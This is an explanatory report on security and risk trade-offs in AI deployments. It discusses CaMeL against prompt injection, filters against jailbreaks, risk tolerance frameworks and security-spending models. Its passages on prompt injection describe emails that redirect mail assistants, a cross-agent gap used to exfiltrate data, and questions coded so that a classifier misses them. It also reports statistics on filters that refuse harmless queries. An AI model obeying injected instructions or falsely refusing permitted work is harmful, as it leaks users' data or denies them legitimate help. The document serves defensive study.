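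A language model trained with differential privacy can have good perplexity and still get more facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then had it write articles on the same topics and checked the claims. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at the stricter setting the hospital would have paid for training that made the model no more accurate. Yet the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one.

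The differences are a few points, and the difference at an epsilon of 16 was not statistically significant for the AI topics. The scores came from an automated grader that did not always agree with people, but five human raters found the same pattern in a sample of 30 topics. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

When facts were rare, the private model stated false ones instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. In a summary of a patient's medication, a false fact stated confidently could be worse than a missing one.

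Some of this accuracy loss is unavoidable with any algorithm, because the definition rules out reliably learning a fact from one record. Suppose a fact appears in only one record, and a model trained without that record would state it with a probability of 1 in a million. With an epsilon of 2, a model trained on the record can state it with a probability of at most about 7 in a million, again leaving $\delta$ aside. If the fact appears in $k$ records, the limit rises to $e^{2k}$ times the original probability, which is about 2% for five records. A private model therefore cannot reliably learn such a fact unless the fact appears in several records. This helps explain the conflict between privacy and fairness, since patients with rare conditions contribute the facts that the model is least able to learn.

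The rest of the gap may shrink with more data, more computing power and better methods. The hospital can also avoid the gap by never training on its records. It can instead give the model a record only when a doctor asks for a summary, and control access to the records in the usual way.

### Protection from prompt injection against usefulness

Differential privacy protects training data, but not the emails an assistant reads while it works, where the danger is prompt injection. The model lacks a separation between instructions and data, but developers can build one around it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

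*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL uses two language models: a privileged model that receives the user's request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model that handles untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to summarise a supplier's emails and save the summary to the project folder. The privileged model writes a short program that searches the mailbox, passes the emails to the quarantined model for a summary, and saves the result. The privileged model never receives the emails. If one of them contains an instruction to forward the summary to a stranger, the program has no step that could do it. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can check each action against security rules.

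This makes the assistant less flexible, because it must plan before it has read anything. If the employee writes "do whatever the supplier asks in the latest email", the privileged model cannot determine which steps to include. Its plan can cover anticipated possibilities, such as a changed delivery date, but it cannot add a step halfway through if an email makes one necessary.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% without protection. The loss in completed tasks varied far more in later tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested systems in which one agent assigns work to several others. The table shows the share of 112 industrial maintenance tasks that each system completed.

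| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

With CaMeL in each agent, the systems lost 21.6 percentage points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that this loss tends to shrink as models become more capable. GPT-5.5 and Flash Lite fit this trend well, but Fable 5 lost more than the much older GPT-4.1. The margins of error are 5 to 9 points, so a buyer should test the particular model rather than rely on the trend.

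Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The plan had no step to check for this, so the system carried on with the wrong data. The researchers also had to specify each tool's output format in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process results it cannot see. A company would have to do this once for each tool.

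The last column of the table covers a gap in the original design. If the mail assistant passes a supplier's text to a second agent as part of a request, the second agent treats the text as a trusted instruction. The researchers used this gap to send applicants' data to an outside address, even though every agent in the system had CaMeL. A company that connects several protected agents therefore can't assume that the whole system is protected. The researchers' extension sends instructions and data through separate channels.

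They measured the security benefit on a different set of tasks, with 949 attacks for each model and design. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the extended version. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, while its success on harmless tasks fell from 86.6% to 73.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to 66.0% with the extended version. On this test alone, the company would have given up 13 to 21 percentage points of usefulness without stopping any more attacks.

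The test used fixed attacks, and a model that passes it may still fail against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL limits which actions an email can trigger, however it is worded. But this limit depends on software that tracks where data came from, and other researchers have found that CaMeL's software sometimes loses track.

The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules on where data may go, so the figures show only the losses from protecting the plan. A malicious email could still make the summary false or influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Stricter rules would block more attacks and probably more legitimate tasks.

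Better models will probably make better plans, so part of this loss should keep shrinking. The part that comes from requests like "do whatever the supplier asks" will remain, because the employee wants the email to decide what happens and the protection exists to prevent that.

### Filters, false alarms and computing costs

A filter tries to catch bad inputs or outputs without changing the assistant's abilities. But it sometimes blocks harmless requests, can slow down the answer, and needs computing power of its own.

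Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, models that check conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company generates training examples for them from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which gives the classifiers their name. They target jailbreaks by users rather than instructions injected through emails, but the trade-offs are of the same kind.

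Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype held up well against human testers but refused too many harmless queries and needed a lot of computing power. An improved version followed within months. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the improved version refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

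The figure for refusals is uncertain because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The computing cost is more certain, and a customer would notice it. If Anthropic had passed it on in full, a hospital with a monthly bill of €10,000 would have paid €2,370 more.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then cut the cost. The earlier system checked questions and answers separately, so attackers could set up a code in the question and get an answer that looked innocent by itself. A classifier that read both together was harder to evade, but cost 50% more to run. The researchers therefore added a cheaper check that examines every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to that classifier.

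In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier. The final system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the earlier one. If the earlier one added 23.7% to the main model's computation, the final one adds a little under 1%, which agrees with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

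False alarms have fallen by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries with the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems, they put the earlier design's rate at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

If a company's staff asked 4,000 harmless questions a day, the system would refuse about 15 of them at a rate of 0.38% and two at 0.05%.

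Making the filter cheaper does not seem to have weakened it. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design. This is encouraging but not conclusive. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Even if the final system is only as robust as the earlier one, it is far cheaper.

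Delay depends mostly on when the filter checks the answer. If it has to read the whole answer before the user sees any of it, a long answer arrives late. Sharma and colleagues required answers to start quickly, so their output filter scores the text as the model produces it and stops the answer as soon as the score is too high. But by then the user may already have read the beginning.

A filter for a company's own mail is unlikely to be as cheap and accurate as a filter for questions about weapons. Few people ask an office assistant about nerve agents, so a weapons filter can let nearly everything through. Malicious emails look much more like ordinary business, and if a thief and a client write the same words, a filter can't tell them apart however much computing power it uses. A stricter filter will then block more clients as well as more thieves. Filters now need much less computing power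 than they used to, but this overlap is inherent in the task.

### Control over data against capability

An organisation that hosts its own model to keep its data in-house usually has to use an open model, one whose weights are public. The best open models are weaker than the best vendor-hosted ones. The research group Epoch AI finds that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and compares the gap in ability to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

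*How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, reports that the lag has narrowed from almost ten months when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months.

Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models lagged closed ones by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests. The hospital should therefore compare models on its own records, which no developer has seen.

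For many uses, a lag of a few months hardly matters. If a hosted model wrote good enough summaries in the summer, an open model can probably do so by the winter, and the hospital gains little from anything better. The lag matters more where every improvement counts. Fraudsters can use the latest models, for example, so a bank's screening may have to keep up with them.

The lag also depends on companies' commercial decisions. It could grow again if the companies that release their weights stopped, or disappear if a leading developer released the weights of its best model.

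Self-hosting also has costs that a capability index doesn't measure. The hospital needs its own servers and staff to run them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, and compressing a model this far can reduce its resistance to attack. The hospital also loses any filters that a host runs around its own model, and would have to build or buy replacements. Anthropic's cheapest check relies on access to the model's internal numbers. Someone who hosts an open model has the same access, but must first train a probe to interpret those numbers.

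### Controls that often cost little

Some controls barely reduce a system's usefulness because they remove something nobody was using. Least privilege is the clearest example. If the mail assistant's users never ask about salaries, they won't notice that it can no longer read the payroll folder. The main drawback is the time it takes to find out what the assistant needs.

The assistant becomes less useful as restrictions block more of the access that people use. Suppose employees ask it about old contracts ten times a month, and the company then removes its access to the contract archive, so they have to spend five minutes looking up each one themselves. The company loses less than an hour a month and keeps the entire archive out of an attacker's reach. Employees would lose far more time if the company cut off the assistant's sensitive tools whenever the assistant read outside mail.

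The time needed for human approval also depends on how many actions need checking. If the assistant sends five messages a day and an employee takes 30 seconds to check each one, checking takes two and a half minutes a day. For a bank agent that releases 2,000 payments a day, the same check takes almost 17 hours of staff time, and the clerks will soon approve payments without reading them. The bank could ask for approval only above a certain amount, but fraudsters who discovered the limit would keep their payments just below it.

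## How an organisation sets its risk tolerance

A bank that lets an AI agent release small payments without a clerk's approval has to choose the maximum amount, and with it how much fraud it is prepared to bear. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST asks organisations to follow any guidelines on tolerance that their sector, profession or regulator has established. Where there are none, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves, but NIST offers no test of what is reasonable.

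NIST does set an upper limit on risk tolerance. Development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is occurring, serious harm is imminent or the risk is catastrophic, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST also warns that trying to remove every risk can waste resources needed for the worst ones. Most decisions about a mail assistant or a fraud filter fall between these extremes.

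### What NIST and ISO ask for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is a chapter that lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve. The organisation should determine and document its risk tolerances, and use them to decide how much risk management it needs. Its executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the residual risk does not exceed its tolerance.

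That last outcome belongs to an item on safety, though. Under the next item, on security, the organisation only evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. A company could follow both items without ever comparing the risk of an attack with a limit. NIST also lets users choose which outcomes to adopt, so a company can say it aligns with the framework without having written down any risk tolerance.

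Version 1.0 of the framework is due for replacement. According to a note added to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which has much to do with risk tolerance. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. It appears to keep the four functions of version 1.0: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that promises in a contract to follow "the NIST framework" should now state which version it means.

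ISO's standards put more emphasis on procedure. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, which covers managing risks of every kind, advises an organisation to specify how much risk it may take, and of what type, at the start of the assessment process. NIST adapted its definition of risk tolerance from ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, Guide 73, but dropped the phrase "after risk treatment". ISO's definition therefore concerns readiness to bear the residual risk, which is what remains once the organisation has applied its controls. Without controls, almost any assistant that reads strangers' mail would exceed a strict limit on leaks, so the limit is only useful if it applies to the residual risk.

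ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts the guidance in ISO 31000 to AI and describes sources of risk specific to AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements against which outside bodies certify organisations. It requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, and to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the risks that remain.

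A company that followed ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have the written criteria that EN 304 223 assumes when it refers to "corporate risk tolerance". But each company chooses its own criteria, so two companies with the same certificate may accept very different risks.

Regulators may also let the organisation set the limit. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI. In its view, AI can add to or change risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk.

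This seems right. A leak of a client's plans does the client no less harm when an AI system causes it, so a looser limit for AI would be hard to justify to that client. Under a single limit for all leaks, a riskier technology needs more controls or less access. A separate risk appetite for AI might stop a board from overlooking a new source of familiar losses, but managers can also prevent that by reporting how much AI contributes to each risk, which the OCC expects banks to work out anyway.

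### From the board's appetite to a working limit

To put these duties into practice, the board states its risk appetite, and managers turn it into limits for each kind of harm. They then sort systems into tiers, each with its own tests, approver and stop condition. Exceptions expire on a set date, and certain events reopen the decision. The table shows how the company with the mail assistant could word each step, first vaguely and then in a form its staff could use. The figures are only examples.

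| Step | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite | We take a balanced approach to AI risk. | We accept clerical errors to save staff time, but we give up convenience to protect client secrets. |
| Limit | We have a low appetite for data loss. | The chance that the assistant causes a leak costing over €1 million is at most 1 in 1,000 a year. |
| Tier | High-risk systems get extra attention. | A system belongs in the top tier if it reads text from outsiders and can send or change anything. |
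| Tests | We test thoroughly before launch. | Testers who did not build the system, and who know its defences, attack it for ten days. We launch only after closing every route by which they got client files out. |
| Approver | Management approves the launch. | The finance director signs after reading the testers' report. |
| Stop condition | We suspend the system if serious problems arise. | If a client file goes to an unapproved address, the engineer on duty turns off sending within 15 minutes. |
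| Exception | We may allow exceptions. | Sales may use the assistant on the contract archive until 31 March. Access then ends unless the finance director signs again. |
| Review | We review our systems regularly. | We decide again when the supplier changes the model, the assistant gains a tool, or someone publishes an attack that works on it. |

The board's statement should help settle arguments, but it doesn't need a number. If the sales team wants the assistant to read every client folder and the security team objects, both can claim to be "balanced", whereas the usable wording favours the security team. This step depends mainly on knowing which losses the company could survive, and directors should know that even if they know little about prompt injection. Managers can help by describing technical risks in business terms. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin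 about a draft guide, explains that executives can then compare these risks with others and divide the budget accordingly.

A "low appetite for data loss" is too vague to use as a limit. "Data loss" could mean one misdirected invoice or an entire mailbox, and nobody can tell when an organisation has exceeded a "low appetite". A usable limit specifies an event, a size of loss, a period and a probability. The organisation needs further limits for other kinds of harm, such as outages and false summaries generated by a model.

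When a harm is hard to express in money, a hospital could instead compare the model with its own staff. If doctors' summaries leave out an allergy once in 2,000 cases, the hospital could require the model to do at least as well. NIST recommends baselines of this kind for systems that replace or assist people, but warns that they are difficult to set up because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. An average error rate may also hide the cases that matter most, because an attacker can choose which patient to target, while doctors' omissions are largely accidental.

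The OCC suggests sorting systems into tiers by their possible consequences, how much authority they have to act, and how closely people oversee them, more than by their technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The mail assistant would therefore move up a tier when it gained the ability to send replies, even if the model stayed the same.

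Basing the tier on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the system can send mail, makes it harder for a team in a hurry to argue that its project isn't "high-risk". Fixed rules will sometimes put a harmless system in the top tier, such as one that reads customers' emails but can only change the colour of a label. The company can grant exceptions in such cases.

A lower-tier model, such as one that drafts advertisements for the studio and has no access to client files, might need only an afternoon of testing and a team leader's signature. For the top tier, the company has to decide what to test as well as how much, since no standard test covers its particular mailbox and tools. NIST has drafted a four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Whichever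 method the company uses, its policy has to make the launch depend on the results, because a policy that only requires testing would allow a launch even after the tests found ways to steal client files.

A stop condition needs an event that someone can observe, a person with the authority to act, a time limit, and a plan for what happens next. If the bank's agent has replaced the clerks who used to release payments, turning it off may leave nobody able to do the work. The bank may then hesitate to stop it even when the condition is clearly met. With regular drills, the bank would discover this problem before an attack.

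Exceptions need an end date because people rarely cancel a permission that causes no visible trouble. If access expires by default, the sales team has to ask for an extension, which it will probably do only if it still needs the archive.

NIST asks organisations to plan periodic reviews and decide how often to hold them, but AI systems can change between reviews. If the company reviews the assistant every January and the supplier replaces the model in February, eleven months could pass before anyone reconsiders the decision. But if every minor update triggers a full review, staff will soon treat the review as a formality. After each update, the company could rerun a short set of tests and reopen the decision only if the results change.

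### How limits go wrong

The company can't check the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year by waiting to see whether a leak occurs. To show with 95% confidence that the true risk is below the limit, it would need about 3,000 years without such a leak, or one leak-free year across 3,000 similar and independent assistants. The supplier's test results can't show this either, because the share of attacks that succeed in a test is not the probability of an expensive leak in a year. NIST also points out that a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that uses its system, and may not disclose how.

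The probability will therefore be an estimate, and the company should supplement it with limits on things it can count. It could cap the number of confidential folders the assistant can read, the days since the last attack test, or the minutes needed to turn off its sending function. These limits measure the loss less directly, but staff can tell when the company has exceeded them.

People can game countable limits. For example, a team judged by its number of reported incidents can improve its score by reporting fewer. NIST warns that measures can be gamed or too simple, and asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. For the mail assistant, one such risk might be that a subtly false summary leads to a bad contract, which nobody may ever trace to an attacker.

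A second problem is that **the person who approves the launch may gain from it**. Suppose the head of sales makes the decision and will get a bonus if the assistant is running by June. They may sincerely believe that the risk is 1 in 2,000 when a neutral observer would put it at 1 in 200, since such estimates are uncertain enough to allow wishful thinking. NIST recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. This helps with the estimate, but the head of sales could still approve the launch after reading an unfavourable one.

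Giving the decision to the head of security creates the opposite bias. Security chiefs get blamed for a breach but get little credit for the hours an assistant saves, so they may reject projects that would be good for the company. The best approver is probably someone who is responsible for both breaches and time saved, which is why the example uses the finance director. In a small firm, the owner may be the only person who fits, but the owner also wants the launch. An outside tester's report would then be a useful check, though the owner could ignore it.

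**Small acceptances can also add up.** If the company runs 40 AI systems and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of an expensive leak, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

if the leaks are independent. Every manager has stayed within the limit, yet the company's overall risk is almost 40 times as high. Since many of the systems may run on the same model, the leaks may not be independent. One new attack could then work on a dozen systems at once. This makes a year with at least one leak less likely than the formula suggests, but a year with many leaks more likely. For a company that could survive one leak but not twelve, that is worse.

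The company can avoid this by setting an overall limit first and dividing it among its systems. With an overall limit of 1 in 100 a year, 40 systems could each have a limit of about 1 in 4,000, or a few valuable systems could have higher limits and the rest lower ones. Someone has to keep track of the total. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), the draft guide that NIST's bulletin announced, recommends using risk registers (lists of known risks) from individual systems and departments to build a risk profile of the whole enterprise.

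The OCC, by contrast, does not require banks to add up their AI risks. The two positions are compatible if an organisation adds up risks by type of harm, whatever technology causes them. The total for leaks should include those from the mail assistant, the old file server and lost laptops.

Finally, **a company may write its tolerance after it has made the decision**. Suppose the assistant has been running for a year when someone estimates the risk of an expensive leak at 1 in 500. Nobody wants to turn it off, so the managers adopt a limit of 1 in 400. The policy looks complete, but it had no effect on the decision. An auditor should be suspicious of a limit that is only slightly looser than the estimated risk and dated after the estimate.

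A company can change a limit for honest reasons. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and a year of use may show that the assistant is worth far more than anyone expected. The company can tell these reasons from excuses by requiring a higher level of approval to change a limit than to approve a system. It could also apply the new limit to every system with the same kind of risk. A manager who wants to raise the limit to 1 in 400 for a favourite project would then have to justify it for all 40 systems.

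### What the 2026 surveys found

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations have AI policies but lack the means to enforce them. The surveys all rely on people's reports about their own organisations, and most of the sponsors sell something that addresses the problems reported.

In IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), IANS faculty member Jeff Brown calls the lack of a defined risk appetite "the single most common governance gap we see". This is an experienced adviser's opinion. IANS, which advises security chiefs, surveyed 113 of them with Artico Search in April and May 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*), but it gives no figure for how many of their organisations lack a defined risk appetite.

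The survey's own figures cover policies and controls. Of the organisations surveyed, 66% had a dedicated AI policy and 61% were aligning with NIST's framework, though "aligning" could involve a lot of work or very little. Only 19% had defences against prompt injection. About 71% had not yet carried out adversarial testing, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 71% would be about eight percentage points, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most organisations like these had not done such testing.

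IANS also reports that companies set limits too late. They deployed AI first, and security teams then had to write policies for tools already in use.

One widely reported survey result needs more caution. On a ten-point scale, security chiefs with mature AI security programmes rated their organisation's current risk at an average of 3.7, while those with immature programmes rated theirs at 7.8. Better programmes may well reduce risk, but the same people judged both the programmes and the risk, and the survey didn't compare their ratings with actual breaches. A security chief who has never tested a system may also be unaware of some of its risks.

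IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* describes CISOs with mature controls as reporting "strong risk tolerance". But a rating of current risk does not show how much risk an organisation is willing to bear. A hospital, for example, could rate its risk at 3 out of 10 and still find that unacceptable.

ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates in the field, polled more than 3,400 people who work in audit, governance, security, privacy and related roles (ISACA, 2026). Asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology, and 13% the security chief, while 20% didn't know. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions before they happen, which makes a working stop condition more important.

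Yet 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. A privacy lawyer or an auditor may not know what the engineers can do, so this figure doesn't measure how many organisations were unable to halt one. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process and tested it regularly.

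The largest of these surveys comes from TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business. Trend Micro's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026) says that TrendAI commissioned Sapio Research to question 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden.

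TrendAI doesn't make clear whether this was one in seven of all respondents (14%) or one in seven of those who had felt pressure (just under 10%). Either way, several hundred people reported it. As a vendor, TrendAI benefits from the impression that companies are taking too much risk. Someone can also feel pressured and still make the right decision. Still, the result supports having an approver who doesn't depend on the launch.

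IANS reports that 66% of organisations have an AI policy, while ISACA and TrendAI both report 38%. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. IANS counted organisations with a "dedicated, stand-alone" policy, whereas the other two counted "comprehensive" ones. Another 30% of ISACA's respondents reported a limited policy, which brings its total to 68%. A director comparing the company with others should therefore check the wording of each survey's question before relying on the percentage.

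Self-assessment can be unreliable even when the question is clear. eSecurity Planet's *The State of AI Risk Management in 2026 Reveals a Growing Confidence Gap* (2026) reports that, of more than 650 senior security leaders surveyed, 90% believed they had visibility into their organisation's AI use, while 59% acknowledged that employees used AI tools without approval. At least 49% therefore said both. Some of them may know which unapproved tools their staff use, but others are probably overconfident.

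An organisation can get better evidence about itself by measuring what happens. If the company with the mail assistant holds a drill and the engineer on duty takes 50 minutes to turn off sending, the company has exceeded its 15-minute limit, even if its managers were confident it would meet it.

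## Deciding which protections are worth their cost

An organisation can often meet the same limit on risk in several ways, some far more expensive than others. To compare them, it can estimate the system's net value per year with each protection in place:

$$V = B - C - n\,p\,L$$

Here $B$ is the yearly benefit of the system, $C$ the yearly cost of the controls, $n$ the number of attempted attacks in a year, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ the loss from each success. The expected yearly loss is $npL$. A control pays for itself if it reduces the expected loss by more than it adds to $C$ and takes away from $B$. For example, a mail filter that costs €20,000 a year and blocks legitimate business worth €5,000 a year has to prevent more than €25,000 of losses a year.

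The company has to count attempts the same way for $n$ and $p$. In one test in *SecPO* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, an automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each task against GPT-5.5 and succeeded on 11.3% of the tasks. A company that receives 200 hostile emails a year and uses this figure for $p$ would expect about 23 successes. That is probably far too many, because 11.3% is the chance of success over a whole series of tries, and each email may be only one try.

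### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A mail assistant faces 200 hostile messages a year, and its owner can run it in three ways. With full autonomy, it reads mail and acts on it without approval. With human approval, an employee confirms each action. In read-only use, it summarises mail but cannot send or change anything. The benefits in the table are net of control costs ($B - C$). A successful attack costs an insurer €250,000 and an advertising studio €20,000.

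| Use | Benefit | Chance of success per message | Expected successes a year | Insurer's net value | Studio's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | €400,000 | 0.5% | 1 | €150,000 | €380,000 |
| Human approval | €300,000 | 0.05% | 0.1 | €275,000 | €298,000 |
| Read-only | €150,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 | €145,000 | €149,600 |

The insurer should choose human approval, which provides €100,000 less benefit than full autonomy but avoids €225,000 of expected losses. The studio would give up the same benefit to avoid only €18,000 of expected losses, so it should let the assistant act alone.

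Both companies need only a rough estimate of their loss from a successful attack. Full autonomy is best if that loss is less than about €111,000, human approval is best from there to about €1.9 million, and read-only use is best from there to €7.5 million. Above that, the company would do better without the assistant.

Errors in the success rates can also change which option is best. If all three rates are ten times higher than the insurer thought, read-only use becomes the best option, netting €100,000 a year, while approval nets €50,000 and full autonomy loses €2.1 million.

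Suppose the insurer's directors have also decided to tolerate at most a 5% chance a year of any breach. If attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance of at least one success in a year is about

$$1 - e^{-np}$$

which is 63% for full autonomy, 9.5% for approval and 2% for read-only use. Only read-only use passes, and it costs the insurer €130,000 a year in expected value compared with approval.

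By moving from approval to read-only use, the insurer gives up €150,000 of benefit to prevent 0.08 breaches a year, or about €1.9 million per breach prevented. The limit makes sense if a breach would do much more damage than the estimated €250,000, for instance because the insurer might lose its largest clients. If the directors are confident in the €250,000 estimate and the insurer could easily survive such a loss, they should probably reconsider the limit.

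A limit on the yearly chance of a breach can also make another control much more valuable. Suppose a clearer approval screen halves an attack's chance of success under human approval to 0.025%. The expected loss falls by only €12,500 a year, but the yearly chance of a breach falls to 4.9%. That is within the limit, so the insurer can use human approval instead of read-only use. It is better off as long as the screen costs less than €142,500 a year.

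### The Gordon-Loeb model

The insurer in the example has only three options. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend when it can choose any amount. In simplified notation, let $E$ be the expected loss without extra security, $z$ the amount spent, and $s(z)$ the share of the expected loss that remains. The company should choose $z$ to maximise

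$$E\,[1 - s(z)] - z$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra euro spent on security reduces the risk, but by less than the one before. A company should therefore keep spending until the next euro would prevent only one euro of expected loss.

To go further, they had to choose formulas for $s(z)$, and they studied two families. In one, each euro removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so $s(z) = e^{-kz}$, where $k$ measures how effective the spending is. If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount $z^*$ satisfies

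$$z^* = \frac{\ln(kE)}{k}, \qquad \frac{z^*}{E} = \frac{\ln(kE)}{kE} \le \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

because $\ln(x)/x$ is never larger than $1/e$. The other family has the same ceiling. The company should therefore never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, if one of these formulas describes its situation.

Suppose a company's expected loss is €250,000 and every €50,000 it spends on security halves the remaining expected loss. The best amount to spend is then about €90,000, or 36% of the original expected loss. If each halving costs €150,000, the best amount drops to about €31,000, and if each costs more than roughly €173,000, the company should spend nothing. The 37% figure is therefore an upper limit, and the right budget may be much lower.

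It isn't always worth spending more to protect a system that is easier to attack. In the family above, spending achieves less when the initial chance of a successful attack is very high. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if that chance is between roughly 10% and 70%. They also describe a company that wants to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret, but so many people know about it that monitoring them all would cost too much.

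The mail assistant might be in a similar position, since nobody knows how to stop a language model from confusing data with instructions. But in Gordon and Loeb's model, spending can reduce only the chance that an attack succeeds, not the number of attacks or the size of the loss. The company can also reduce the loss by giving its assistant less to read, which is often cheaper.

The model covers only one threat and one period, and it assumes that the company cares only about the average result. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and note that a company that dislikes risk should spend more. They also assume no start-up costs. If the company had to spend €50,000 before any protection worked, the ceiling for an expected loss of €250,000 would rise by 20 percentage points. However, the ceiling holds for at least one of the families even if some risk remains however much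 the company spends, as seems to be the case with prompt injection.

The insurer's best choice in the invented example is above the 37% ceiling. Approval costs €100,000 in lost benefit, which is 40% of the €250,000 expected loss under full autonomy. A manager who treated 37% as a rule would reject approval and leave the insurer €125,000 a year worse off. This doesn't contradict Gordon and Loeb, who assume that spending can vary smoothly, whereas the insurer has to choose between fixed options.

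The ceiling can also fail when spending does vary smoothly. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the formula

$$s(z) = \left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^k$$

where $b$ is the amount that removes the risk completely. With $k = 3$, the best spending can reach 44% of the expected loss, and it approaches 50% as $k$ gets close to 2. Willemson showed how to adjust the formula so that it meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If one of those conditions, a technical one about smoothness, is relaxed, $k$ can approach 1 and the best spending can approach 100%. Each euro then removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left, so a company with an expected loss of €100,000 should willingly pay €95,000 to get rid of it. Hausken had published earlier counterexamples, but these departed further from the original assumptions.

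Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think any of Gordon and Loeb's formulas matches a real case. This matters more to a company than the exact ceiling, because to use the model, the company must know how quickly its own risk falls as it spends more. Hardly anyone has measured that for prompt injection.

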